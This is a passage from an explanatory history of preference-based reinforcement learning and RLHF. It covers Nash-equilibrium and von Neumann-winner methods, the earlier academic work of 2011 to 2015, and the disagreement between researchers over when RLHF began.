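This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither of two competing players can gain by changing strategy. The algorithm approaches it by repeatedly improving the policy against a blend of its current version and the original model. Without a penalty, the solution to the earlier example of the road, the bridge and the tunnel is the unbeaten mixture of all three.

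Busa-Fekete and colleagues had proved in 2014 that such mixtures exist under certain conditions, and DeepMind may have taken the idea from them. Munos and colleagues knew the earlier work, since they cited the racing papers of 2013 and 2014 for comparing and ranking policies, as well as the two founding papers of 2011 and the 2017 survey.

However, the racing algorithm did not look for a mixture. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) gave algorithms for finding an unbeaten mixture, which it called a von Neumann winner. John von Neumann had proved in 1928 that such a mixture exists in every finite game of this kind. The DeepMind method probably owes more to game theory and bandit research than to the racing papers. But the Marburg group had already brought circular preferences into reinforcement learning, and the DeepMind researchers acknowledged its work.

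### How the groups describe the history

Researchers from the three groups date the start of RLHF earlier than Ouyang and colleagues do. Kaufmann, Weng, Bengs and Hüllermeier date its modern form to 2011 in their survey, and Akrour treated "preference-based reinforcement learning" and "RLHF" as synonyms in 2024.

These authors have a stake in the matter, since Hüllermeier and Akrour each co-wrote one of the 2011 papers and Paul Weng co-wrote the racing paper. But the best evidence for their account comes from the laboratories, where Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they followed INRIA's basic approach. If RLHF means fitting a score to human comparisons and training a policy on it, Ouyang and colleagues dated its origin at least six years too late. Their date is defensible only if the term covers only systems with deep neural networks.

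The two accounts also differ over what later researchers gained and lost. Kaufmann and colleagues see a continuous field that has grown to include more kinds of feedback. Akrour is more critical, especially of pooling the answers of many people. Ouyang and colleagues had already accepted part of this criticism when they wrote that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than human values in general.
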